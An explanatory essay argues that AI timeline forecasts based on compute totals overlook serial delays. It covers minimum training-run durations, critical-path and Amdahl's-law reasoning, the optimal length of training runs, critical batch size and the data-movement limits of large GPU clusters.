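# Serial time and iteration delays as limits on AI timelines that compute totals leave out

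## What a compute total measures and what it omits

Transformative AI means AI systems whose effect on the economy and society would compare with that of the industrial revolution. Many people who forecast its arrival start from computation, or "compute", the arithmetic that chips perform when a developer trains an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Compute is a convenient measure because researchers can count it and because it has grown quickly and fairly steadily. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year.

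Critics of these forecasts object that some steps towards transformative AI must happen in sequence and take calendar time however many chips are available. A training run has to end before anyone can study the finished model, and researchers often need the results of one experiment before they know which to run next. The objection can apply even if the forecaster is exactly right about the amount of compute.

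### How a compute-centric forecast works

Forecasters first estimate how many FLOP would suffice to train transformative AI with the algorithms of some base year. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report is a well-known attempt. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra combined six comparisons with biology into one probability distribution, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In the discussion under *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author gives a narrower estimate, centred on about 1e32 FLOP (a 1 followed by 32 zeros) with 2023 algorithms and with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

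Next comes a projection of how fast the largest training run will grow. Tom Davidson's report on the speed of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, breaks the size of that run into three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here means the efficiency of the training algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the arithmetic, software has doubled, and each physical FLOP counts as two. Since the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson guessed that, once investors recognized the value of advanced AI, world spending on compute would double about every three years, FLOP per dollar would at first double at the same rate, and software would double every 2.2 years. For a while, developers could also devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single run. He estimated that the combined growth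 would average about half an order of magnitude a year.

He then estimated that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need about four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to perform 20% of them. In the simplest version of his calculation, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so getting from one to the other takes eight years. His full model includes the help that AI systems give to research, which shortens the period, but the method is still to find the year when the available compute reaches the compute required.

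Forecasters still build on this link. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) ties compute to AI systems' time horizon and works out how slower growth in compute would affect that horizon's growth. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate.

### One total, many durations

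The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the useful FLOP each chip performs per second, times the number of seconds. Suppose a run needs 1e27 FLOP and each chip delivers 4e14 useful FLOP per second. Then 100,000 chips take about 289 days, and a million chips take about 29. In theory, 29 million chips finish in a day. The compute total is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show how long the run takes.

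Past growth in compute totals reflects both more computing power and longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in frontier models' training compute since 2018.

Money is the first obstacle to doing the job in a day with 29 million chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, on around 16,000 chips for around two months, and a company that bought 29 million for a one-day run would need another use for them afterwards. Even with enough chips, a run has a minimum duration, because training proceeds in optimizer steps, each of which updates the model's weights and needs the result of the step before. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* provides a method for roughly estimating that minimum. Under a standard rule for balancing model size against data, a run of 1e27 FLOP trains about 2.9 trillion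 parameters on about 58 trillion tokens (fragments of text), which takes some 14 million steps at 4 million tokens per step. Within each step, the chips must pass results to one another layer by layer, forwards and then backwards. With Epoch's illustrative figures of 120 layers and 9 microseconds per exchange, a step takes at least about 4.3 milliseconds. The whole run therefore lasts at least 17 hours, even if the arithmetic takes no time.

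The one-day run would probably miss its target, even though a day is just above the 17-hour minimum. Epoch AI estimates that a three-month run can no longer use its chips efficiently beyond about 2e28 FLOP, because moving data starts to take longer than calculating. The one-day run would need more than four times as much arithmetic per second as a three-month run of that size, on a smaller model that is harder to divide among chips. Much of the hardware would be idle, so each chip would average less than the assumed 4e14 useful FLOP per second. Buying another 100 million chips would not bring the run below 17 hours. Developers can lower that minimum by putting more data into each step, but only up to a point.

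### Serial dependency and the critical path

Optimizer steps are serially dependent, meaning that each step cannot start until the previous one has finished, so extra resources cannot make them overlap. Computer scientists who study parallel algorithms therefore distinguish a computation's "work", the number of operations it contains, from its "span", the time taken by the longest chain of operations that must run in order. Adding processors cannot reduce the run time below the span. A compute total measures work. In the example above, the work is 1e27 FLOP and the span is about 17 hours, and the span cannot be calculated from the work without knowing how the run is organised.

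Engineers planning large projects faced the same difficulty in the 1950s. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, concluded that planners need a way to describe how the many tasks in a project relate to one another. Kelley's 1961 mathematical treatment, *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling: Mathematical Basis*, gives each component of a project a place in the sequence, a duration and a cost. A forecast based on compute totals includes something like the cost but omits sequence and duration.

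The critical path is the longest chain of serially dependent steps in a project, and it sets the shortest possible duration. Suppose a developer needs four months to train a model and then two months to test it, while a separate team spends three months building the product around it. The critical path is training followed by testing, which takes six months. If the product team doubles in size and finishes in half the time, the project still takes six months. *Linear programming*, published by the Project Management Institute, gives the general rule that shortening an activity off the longest path does not shorten the project. Halving the training time, by contrast, shortens the project to four months. Halving it again shortens the project to three months, but further cuts to training gain nothing because the product team's work, on its original schedule, also takes three months.

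### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering shows how quickly such gains run out. Amdahl (1967) disputed colleagues' expectation that the next large advances would come from connecting many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went on "data management housekeeping", which appeared to be sequential. A specialised system might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Even after such a cut, the housekeeping would limit the machine to five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors did the rest.

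Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name, in the notation of Saylor Academy, an online education provider, is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that can be accelerated, and s is the factor by which it accelerates. If extra compute can speed up nine months of a ten-month project but not the remaining month, p is 0.9. If those nine months of work go ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 months, a speed-up of 5.3. If they go a hundred times faster, it takes 1.09 months, a speed-up of 9.2. Even with unlimited acceleration, the project still takes one month, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed ten.

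Gustafson (1988) gave a well-known reply in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reporting results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Three of the laboratory's programs had serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula limits speed-ups to roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021, which he obtained by enlarging the problem along with the machine. He argued that people who acquire a more powerful computer usually run a bigger problem in about the same time, rather than the old problem in less time, and that the serial part barely grows.

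AI developers have behaved much as Gustafson described, or gone further. The original Transformer, the 2017 model on which today's language models are based, trained on 8 chips for 12 hours, according to Epoch AI. Llama 3.1 405B used 2,000 times as many chips and trained for about 120 times as long. Gustafson's argument is a good reply to anyone who doubts that huge clusters are useful, but it does little to help a forecaster, because he holds the running time constant, and the running times of successive models add up. If five generations of models must follow one another and each takes three months to train, they take fifteen months however large the clusters are. Amdahl's formula is the relevant one for estimating how soon a given series of steps can end. How much of AI research is such a series is disputed, as the title of one essay, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, suggests.

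### The argument in premises

The objection to forecasts from compute totals can now be put in four lines:

1. Progress towards transformative AI needs a chain of steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before.
2. Each step has a minimum duration.
3. Buying more compute does not remove that minimum.
4. Therefore a forecast from compute totals alone can give too early a date.

Serial delays affect the timeline only when compute arrives faster than people can use it. If the required compute takes eight years to accumulate, and the chain of steps takes five years over the same period, compute sets the date and the delays don't affect it.

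Compute-centric forecasts often extrapolate past growth in algorithmic efficiency, and that trend already reflects the time researchers spent waiting for training runs and experiments. Adding those delays again would count them twice. This argument seems right as long as the future pace resembles the past one. It is much weaker for forecasts in which AI systems make research several times faster, because a wait that once took up a tenth of each research cycle could then take up most of it. Davidson acknowledges that his model ignores deployment lags and other delays, and he lengthened his estimates by roughly 30% to allow for them and for unmodelled work such as gathering data.

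How much these delays change a predicted date depends on the forecast. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, an uncertainty of three orders of magnitude either way in the compute requirement shifts the date by six years either way, and a delay of some months is small by comparison. Delays matter more in faster scenarios. In a tenth of Davidson's simulations, going from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them takes 0.8 years or less. A single three-month training run would take up almost a third of 0.8 years.

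### Technical, economic and institutional limits

The second premise covers minimums of quite different sorts, and they respond to different things.

A limit is technical if a step cannot go faster with the available methods and hardware, however much anyone spends. The 17 hours of unavoidable communication between chips are a technical limit, because only better hardware or another way of training would reduce them.

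A limit is economic if a longer or shorter step is possible but not worthwhile. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues that very long runs lose out to runs that start later with better chips and algorithms. Because prices fall over time, developers who rent a small part of a cloud provider's capacity gain by waiting and then training briefly on many more chips. Investors also impose economic limits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that they will fund expansion in stages, checking the returns from each stage before committing to the next. Economic limits change with the stakes, so a company or government that thought a month's lead would be decisive might pay for speed that looks wasteful today.

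A limit is institutional if the delay comes from people's work or choices, such as safety tests, regulatory approval, or reorganising an office around a new tool. Davidson expects shorter deployment lags in AI research and chip production than in products for the public, because those fields have fewer regulations and no customers who distrust AI. A decision can remove an institutional limit overnight or double it.

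Most delays mix the three, which are easy to confuse. The run of 1e27 FLOP has a technical minimum of 17 hours but takes 289 days on 100,000 chips, and nearly all of the difference is economic. The length of present training runs is therefore not proof of a hard technical barrier, but anyone who expects runs to approach 17 hours still has to explain why someone would pay for that.

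## How long a training run can usefully last

A developer that cannot get more chips can still put more compute into a model by training it for longer. Beyond some length, a longer run is no longer worthwhile, because a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms can finish on the same day with a better model.

A long training run can finish sooner if it starts later on faster hardware. Astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues analyzed this trade-off for large calculations in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* in 1999, when the computing power available at a given price was doubling every 18 months. They asked when a researcher with a fixed budget should buy a computer. Suppose a calculation would take 41.2 months on the best machine affordable today. If the researcher waits a year to buy a machine, the calculation takes 26 months and finishes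 38 months from now, about three months earlier than if it had started immediately. Any calculation that needs less than 26 months on current hardware finishes earliest if it starts immediately.

### The best length is one over the growth rate

Sevilla and colleagues applied the idea to AI training. Their developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, T, and chooses only the start date, S. The developer buys chips on that date and uses them until the deadline. If H(S) is the computing power that a dollar buys at S, then

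compute per dollar = H(S) × (T − S)

If a training run must end at a fixed date T, starting it earlier makes it longer but commits it to worse chips. The total compute from a run that starts at date S is proportional to H(S) × (T − S), where H(S) is the performance of the chips available at the start. If H grows exponentially at rate g, the derivative of this total with respect to S is proportional to H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when the run's length, T − S, is 1/g. That length gives the most compute.

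A developer could find the same answer by asking each month whether to wait another month before starting. With 20 months left, waiting a month gives up a twentieth of the training time, so it is worthwhile only if chips improve by more than about 5% in that month. As the deadline approaches, each month becomes a larger share of the time left, and the loss from waiting equals the gain when the time left is 1/g, where g is the rate at which chips improve.

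Sevilla and colleagues assumed that hardware's computing power per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, which makes g about 0.281 a year and the best length of a training run about 3.6 years. The same formula with a doubling time of 18 months gives the 1999 paper's figure of 26 months.

Compute per dollar falls gradually on either side of the best run length, 1/g, although people often call 1/g a limit. A run x times the best length gets x·e^(1−x) of the maximum compute per dollar, so a run half as long as the best one gets 82% and a run twice as long gets 74%.

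### Better algorithms, bigger budgets and chips added mid-run

A developer who waits may also gain better algorithms and a bigger budget, and the growth rates of both add to g. Sevilla and colleagues used a rate of 0.541 a year for algorithms, based on Hernandez and Brown's finding that efficiency rose 44-fold in seven years. With hardware and algorithms together, the best length is 1/(0.281 + 0.541), or 1.2 years. Spending on large runs was growing at about 1.03 a year, and including it shortens the best length to 6.5 months.

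Both results assume that the developer buys every chip at the start. A developer who can add chips as money comes in has no reason to wait for a bigger budget. If algorithms don't improve, growing budgets then no longer affect the calculation, and the longest useful run is again 3.6 years.

When algorithms are improving, the best length for a training run depends on the developer's budget. In a case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, the developer buys chips throughout the run but keeps the algorithms it started with. At the growth rates they assume, about two-fifths of the compute comes from chips bought during the run. That compute would have been available whatever the start date, and starting early commits it to older algorithms. The best length is therefore 10.2 months, compared with 1.2 years for a developer with a fixed budget.

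| What improves over time | When the developer buys chips | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | At the start | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, budgets | Throughout the run | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, algorithms | At the start | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms, budgets | Throughout the run | 10.2 months |
| Hardware, budgets | At the start | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms, budgets | At the start | 6.5 months |

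Some discussions still cite 2.5 months as the shortest case. That figure came from an overestimate of budget growth that was corrected in June 2023. The figure still appears in older copies of the article and in the current version's conclusion, although the table beneath that conclusion gives 6.5 months.

### The 2025 update

Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, repeated the calculation for Epoch AI with newer estimates. They took algorithms to improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. The natural logarithm turns each yearly factor into a growth rate:

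1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 / (1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% confidence interval for the best training run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve, which could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year. If hardware improves 1.35-fold a year, the best length is 12 months when algorithms improve twofold and just under six months when they improve sixfold.

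Emberson and Edelman left rising budgets out of their main case because developers can now, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. The May 2026 case weakens that reason, since adding chips cancels the effect of rising budgets only when algorithms aren't improving. If budgets still grow at the 2022 rate, the May 2026 formula with the 2025 figures for algorithms and hardware gives about 6.6 months, so the 8.6-month figure may be somewhat high.

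They also measured how fast runs were getting longer, using 38 language models released since 2020 that were each among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Training time in this group grew about 1.4-fold a year. If that continues, it will reach the best length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

### How long runs have lasted

The individual durations that Epoch AI has collected make the trend look less steady. These are some of the largest language models on its list:

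| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | 15 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 6.3e23 | 38 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5e24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | 90 |

Training runs lengthened quickly up to GPT-4 and then stayed at about three months. If they had lengthened 1.4-fold a year after GPT-4, they would have taken about 180 days by the time of Grok 3. The evidence for this plateau comes from only a handful of models, and the data on durations is incomplete because, according to Epoch AI's *AI models*, some developers disclose only that training took "months". Still, the plateau is a reason to doubt that frontier runs will reach eight or nine months by 2027.

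A shortage of chips should have pushed developers towards longer training runs, since doubling a run's length halves the number of chips it needs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports an estimate that a pretraining run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for months. If developers have mostly chosen not to lengthen their runs, the likely reason is that releasing a model late loses them customers and attention, an effect the 1/g formula leaves out.

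For the rest of 2025 and 2026, the published durations come mainly from smaller models. EXAONE 4.0, released by the South Korean company LG in July 2025, trained for 133 days with less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open language model, reports that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days of pretraining and about nine days of post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. After the release, the developers continued the best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days to produce an improved version.

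*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an even smaller model, breaks down both the time and the chip-hours. Pretraining took about 23 days on up to 512 chips. The developers then trained the model on long texts for 20 hours, followed by seven days of mid-training on 64 chips and around ten days of post-training. Everything after pretraining used about 7% of the chip-hours but, if the stages ran one after another, over 40% of the time. A forecast that counts only FLOP would give those 18 days very little weight.

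It can be hard to say where one model's training begins and ends. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* gives the example of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one. If the large model's compute counts toward the smaller model's total, the large model's training time arguably counts too.

### Longer runs and the growth of compute

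Epoch AI's estimate that longer runs account for a third of the growth in frontier training compute seems inconsistent with its more recent figures. Epoch AI suggests elsewhere that training compute may keep growing fivefold a year. Growth factors multiply, so it is natural to compare their logarithms, and a 1.4-fold annual increase in run length would then account for only 21% of the growth (ln 1.4 / ln 5).

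The third comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis that starts earlier, in 2018. In that analysis, the speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Epoch AI divided the logarithm of each factor by the sum of the three logarithms, which gives training time a 33% share. The three factors multiply to only about 3.6-fold a year, while training compute measured directly grew 4.17-fold. The two rates differ because many models are missing at least one of the three figures. Dividing by the logarithm of 4.17 instead lowers the share to 30%.

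The estimates of a third and a fifth differ mostly because they cover different periods and models. A third fits the years when runs lengthened from days or weeks to three months, but it is a poor guide to the years since. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 and trained for slightly less time, so longer runs contributed nothing to that increase.

### Where the model departs from practice

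No developer sets out to maximise compute per dollar by a fixed date. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many labs start runs at different times, so the most compute-intensive release in any given quarter will come from the lab whose run was closest to the best length. This would hold if labs had similar budgets and effective compute per dollar fell sharply for shorter or longer runs. But at 2025 growth rates, a three-month run gets about two-thirds as much effective compute per dollar as a run of the best length, 8.6 months, that ends on the same day, and a lab can make up the difference by spending 50% more. A year-long run gets only about 6% less than the 8.6-month run.

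Past runs give the theory little support as an account of how developers decide. In a sample of 95 runs up to about 2023, the chips were on average two and a half years old. If developers were trading run length against the cost-effectiveness of their chips, longer runs should have used less cost-effective chips, but that was true in almost no year. The EngGPT2 team trained a 2026 model on A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. New chip designs also arrive only every year or two, so a lab that delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets the same chips anyway. Sevilla and colleagues think these jumps in hardware would change the best length by a few months at most, but that is a large change relative to a best length of 8.6 months.

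Nearly all the recorded runs are shorter than the calculated limits, as the model predicts. But we would expect the same if developers had never thought about the trade-off and simply wanted to release something soon.

The formula assumes that a developer keeps the algorithms it starts with. In practice, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model made during training, and can resume from one with more chips or a changed method. The Olmo 3 team, for example, moved from 512 chips to 1,024 after nine and a half days of pretraining. If a developer could apply every new algorithm to a partly trained model immediately, while keeping its original chips, a similar calculation gives a best length of ln(1 + g_S/g_H)/g_S, where g_S is the growth rate for algorithms and g_H the rate for hardware. With the 2025 figures, that is about 17 months. This is still far below the 3.3 years for hardware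 alone, because the early months of such a run use poor algorithms and contribute little.

Upgrading an old model can also take more training than starting again. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had the longest run on Epoch AI's list, at 296 days. OpenAI changed its design and settings along the way, then used the final version of the code to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent needed about a fifth of the training and won 98% of its games against the old one. But OpenAI couldn't have started with that code, because much of it came from lessons learned during the long run.

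The formula assigns the full price of the chips to a single run, even though the chips have other uses. Developers who rent a small part of a cloud provider's capacity avoid paying that full price, but the largest runs are too big for this. Their developers own or lease whole clusters and keep them busy between runs. According to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), the run that produces a named model is only the last step, after running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released.

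A developer whose chips are already installed gains better algorithms by waiting to start a run, but not better chips. Its best run length is 1/ln 3 years, or 10.9 months. Each further month of training also takes chips away from experiments, which the formula omits and which probably favours shorter runs. Emberson and Edelman include hardware progress in the calculation because buying chips now means giving up better ones later. That seems right for a company deciding when to build a cluster, but less relevant to one deciding how to use a cluster it already has.

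Sevilla and colleagues expect hardware failures and bugs to make long runs less attractive, since a developer may have to throw away weeks of work. They cite the logbook for OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained on 128 servers. Meta reported that it could not train continuously for more than a day or two because staff had to find and repair faults by hand, but it still finished in about 33 days. An unstable cluster also delayed the Olmo 3 team, whose set of short post-training runs should have taken about 18 hours but took several days.

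### A ceiling that moves with the pace of progress

Faster progress raises g, which shortens the best run. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the best length in the 2025 calculation would fall from 8.6 months to 4.6. If they stopped improving, it would rise to 3.3 years. Forecasters should therefore be careful about assuming that the ceiling slows progress, because a low ceiling is partly a result of fast progress. The ceiling also doesn't force anyone to wait, since a developer can train for less time. How much less is a technical question, and it becomes pressing if automated researchers shorten the best run to weeks.

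The ceiling affects timelines by ending one source of growth in compute. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and that longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4 to that growth. Once runs stop lengthening, growth falls to about 3.6-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years instead of 1.4. A forecast that requires four more orders of magnitude is then delayed by about a year and a half. But if runs have stayed near three months since 2023, recent growth in compute already reflects the loss, and subtracting it from a trend based on those years would count it twice.

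Developers can use more chips to make up for the growth in compute they lose when training runs stop getting longer. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. A developer that always used all of the largest site for the same number of days would increase its training compute at that rate. To grow faster, it would have to spread its runs over several sites. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could also expand by taking a larger share.

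A developer whose runs last three months could also extend a run to the ceiling of 8.6 months, which would put nearly three times as much compute into a model without buying more chips. It could make this gain only once, and the model would come out more than five months later.

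## How far more chips can shorten a training run

A developer can finish training a model sooner by spreading the work over more chips, until moving data takes longer than calculating and, eventually, only the steps that must run one after another remain. Recent runs have probably been well short of both limits. How far short depends largely on how much data a developer can usefully put into each optimizer step, which researchers have measured mostly on small models.

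### Inside one optimizer step

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large tables of numbers called weights. In pretraining, each optimizer step starts with a batch of text, typically several million tokens. In the forward pass, the first layer processes the text and passes its output to the second, and so on until the model has predicted each next token. The loss measures how far off the predictions were. In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer back to the first to calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change to each weight would affect the loss. Chips that processed different parts of the batch then combine their gradients, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

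*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) identifies two serial dependencies in training. Each step needs the weights from the step before, and within a step, a layer cannot start on a piece of text until the previous layer has finished with it. Developers can divide almost everything else among chips. They can give different chips different parts of the batch, different slices of a layer's weights, or different layers. When they split up the layers, pieces of the batch follow one another through the chips as on an assembly line. This processes more text per second, but no single piece gets through sooner, because it must still pass through every layer in order.

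The earlier 17-hour minimum came from this formula:

minimum duration = (training tokens / tokens per step) × minimum time per step

More chips can shorten each step, down to its minimum. To take fewer steps, a developer needs bigger batches. (In reinforcement learning, a step also has to wait for the model to finish its attempts at a task, which can take much longer.)

### The critical batch size

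The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all text, much as a poll estimates a country's opinion. A bigger batch gives a more accurate estimate, so the developer can change the weights more in each step. Once the estimate is accurate enough, extra data adds little. The critical batch size is the size beyond which adding more data to each batch no longer cuts the number of steps in proportion.

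McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2018. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, give their formula for the steps and data that a model needs to reach a given loss:

(steps / minimum steps − 1) × (data / minimum data − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is the minimum data divided by the minimum steps. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and uses twice the minimum data. Quadrupling the batch from there cuts the steps by only 37.5% and uses 2.5 times as much data. Even an infinitely large batch would only halve the steps needed at the critical batch size.

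McCandlish and colleagues (2018) estimated the critical batch size from how much the gradient varies between examples. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method relies on assumptions that language-model training usually breaks, such as a simpler optimizer than the one developers use. Merrill and colleagues instead measured the critical batch size directly. They took copies of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from various points in training, trained each copy on another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. For both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens. The 2018 method gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

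The rise during training makes sense because a poor model can learn something from almost any text, but as it improves, it needs many examples to reveal its remaining errors.

Zhou and colleagues found a different problem with the 2018 theory. Many developers now keep the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, constant for most of a run. Under that schedule, small batches need less data than large ones to reach a moderate loss but more data to reach a low one, which contradicts the theory's formula. Large batches may therefore waste less data than the theory implies.

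### How many steps a large run needs

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured how the critical batch size grows. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and defined the critical batch as the largest one that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect proportionality would imply. With the amount of data fixed, larger models had almost the same critical batch size as smaller ones. With the model fixed, more data raised it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) restates their fit in tokens, where D is the number of training tokens:

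critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

Llama 3.1 405B trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. For a run of that size, the formula gives a batch of about 36 million tokens, and so about 420,000 steps. At the earlier minimum of 4.3 milliseconds per step, communication between chips would take half an hour in total. The real run took 89 days because the chips had so much arithmetic to do. The earlier 17-hour minimum for a run of 1e27 FLOP assumed 4 million tokens per step. Using the formula's batch size instead would cut it to about an hour.

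Bigger runs still need more steps, because the critical batch size grows more slowly than the data. Under this fit, ten times as much data takes 3.4 times as many steps.

The fit is unreliable at this scale because the longest runs behind it used roughly 25 billion tokens, so applying it to 15 trillion means extrapolating about 600-fold. Some evidence suggests that the true critical batch size is higher than the fit predicts. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), batches of up to 2 million tokens had almost no effect on the loss of a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens, while the fit predicts a critical size of about 1.2 million for that run. The two tests use different definitions and training methods, so the gap may mean little. Merrill and colleagues' plateau suggests a lower critical batch size. If it stays at 17 million tokens however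 long training lasts, 15 trillion tokens need about 890,000 steps.

Other researchers have estimated the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of data and is generally smaller than the critical batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares several of these estimates, in which the optimal batch size grows as the amount of data raised to a power between 0.38 and 0.69. For 15 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, they range from 14 million to 100 million tokens per step. When Schaipp refitted one of these rules without the runs that used the most data, its exponent fell from 0.58 to 0.47. At 15 trillion tokens, that change cuts the predicted batch size from about 23 million tokens to 9 million.

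Schaipp also proposes a formula for the loss that counts steps and batch size separately:

loss = E + A/(model size)^α + B/(batch size)^β + C/(steps)^γ

The other letters are constants fitted to past runs. The last term falls only if the developer trains for more steps, so beyond some point a bigger batch cannot make up for too few steps.

This uncertainty matters mainly for runs much larger than Llama 3.1's and for developers who want to finish in days. For a run the size of Llama 3.1's, even 14 million tokens per step would mean about 1.1 million steps and less than an hour and a half of unavoidable communication.

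### When extra chips stop helping

Dividing a training run's arithmetic among more chips helps only while each chip's share stays large enough. Each share is like a block with three dimensions, two from a layer's table of weights and one from the batch. The amount of arithmetic is proportional to the block's volume, while the amount of data moved in and out is proportional to its surface area. Smaller blocks have less volume relative to their surface area, so if the work is divided too finely, the chips spend their time waiting for data.

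Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to find out when this happens. For a run of a given size, it searches for the fastest way to divide the work and the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. They assumed about 20 training tokens per parameter and defined the efficient range as runs in which chips achieve at least 80% of what a single chip could sustain. They found the limit of about 2e28 FLOP mentioned earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips and ordinary dense models, which use all their weights on every token. For sparse models, which use only some of their weights on each token, the efficient range ends at about 7e28 FLOP.

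Past that point, extra chips still help, but less. Doubling the cluster makes the run only about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast, according to their rough scaling rule. The gain stops altogether when latency, the minimum delay for each operation, takes up the whole run. They calculate that limit in four stages:

1. Each layer in their simplified model needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and, at a minimum, two more in sequence in the backward pass. A model with 100 layers therefore has a chain of 400 multiplications in every step.
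2. Each multiplication takes at least the 9 microseconds used in the earlier example. About half of that is the shortest time they measured on Nvidia's older A100 chip, and the rest allows for communication. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months has room for about 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens each, they cover almost 9 quadrillion tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 440 trillion parameters, which takes about 2e31 FLOP.

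Under these assumptions, no number of chips can complete a larger run in three months. This limit is very sensitive to the assumptions, because the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size and the square of the run's length, and shrinks with the square of the number of layers and the square of the latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the limit accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude. They also ignore chip failures, which makes their estimates optimistic.

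A three-month run of 2e31 FLOP is in any case unaffordable. At the rental prices of September 2024, even 1e30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars. The limits are more relevant to shorter runs. The first row of this table gives their results for dense models on H100s, and the other rows scale them by the square of the duration, with batch size and depth unchanged:

| Length of run | Largest efficient run (FLOP) | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
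|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2e28 | 2e31 |
| One month | 2e27 | 3e30 |
| One week | 1e26 | 1e29 |
| One day | 2e24 | 3e27 |

Grok 3, the largest run in the earlier list of training times, used 3.5e26 FLOP, reportedly on about 100,000 H100s for 90 days. By this scaling, roughly 750,000 H100s could have done the same work efficiently in about 12 days. If the estimate of 2e28 FLOP is ten times too high or too low, the run would have taken five weeks or four days, respectively. Developers could therefore have made their largest runs much shorter than three months, but only with several times as many chips.

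As training runs grow, adding chips can shorten them less. If the compute in the largest run grows 4.2-fold a year, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, the shortest run that still uses chips efficiently roughly doubles in length every year unless hardware or methods improve. Starting from Grok 3, that shortest run would reach three months around the end of 2027. A developer could still train faster by using its chips less efficiently.

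### What would loosen the limit

Faster chips do not necessarily help. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that efficient three-month runs could be slightly larger on A100s, at 3e28 FLOP, than on the newer H100s. The H100 systems do about three times as much arithmetic per second, but their network connections are only twice as fast, so the chips wait for data sooner. Better connections help more, especially in combination with lower latency:

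| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s with fast links in groups of eight | 2e28 |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 1e29 |
| Fast links between all chips | 4e29 |
| Fast links between all chips and a tenth of the latency | 5e31 |

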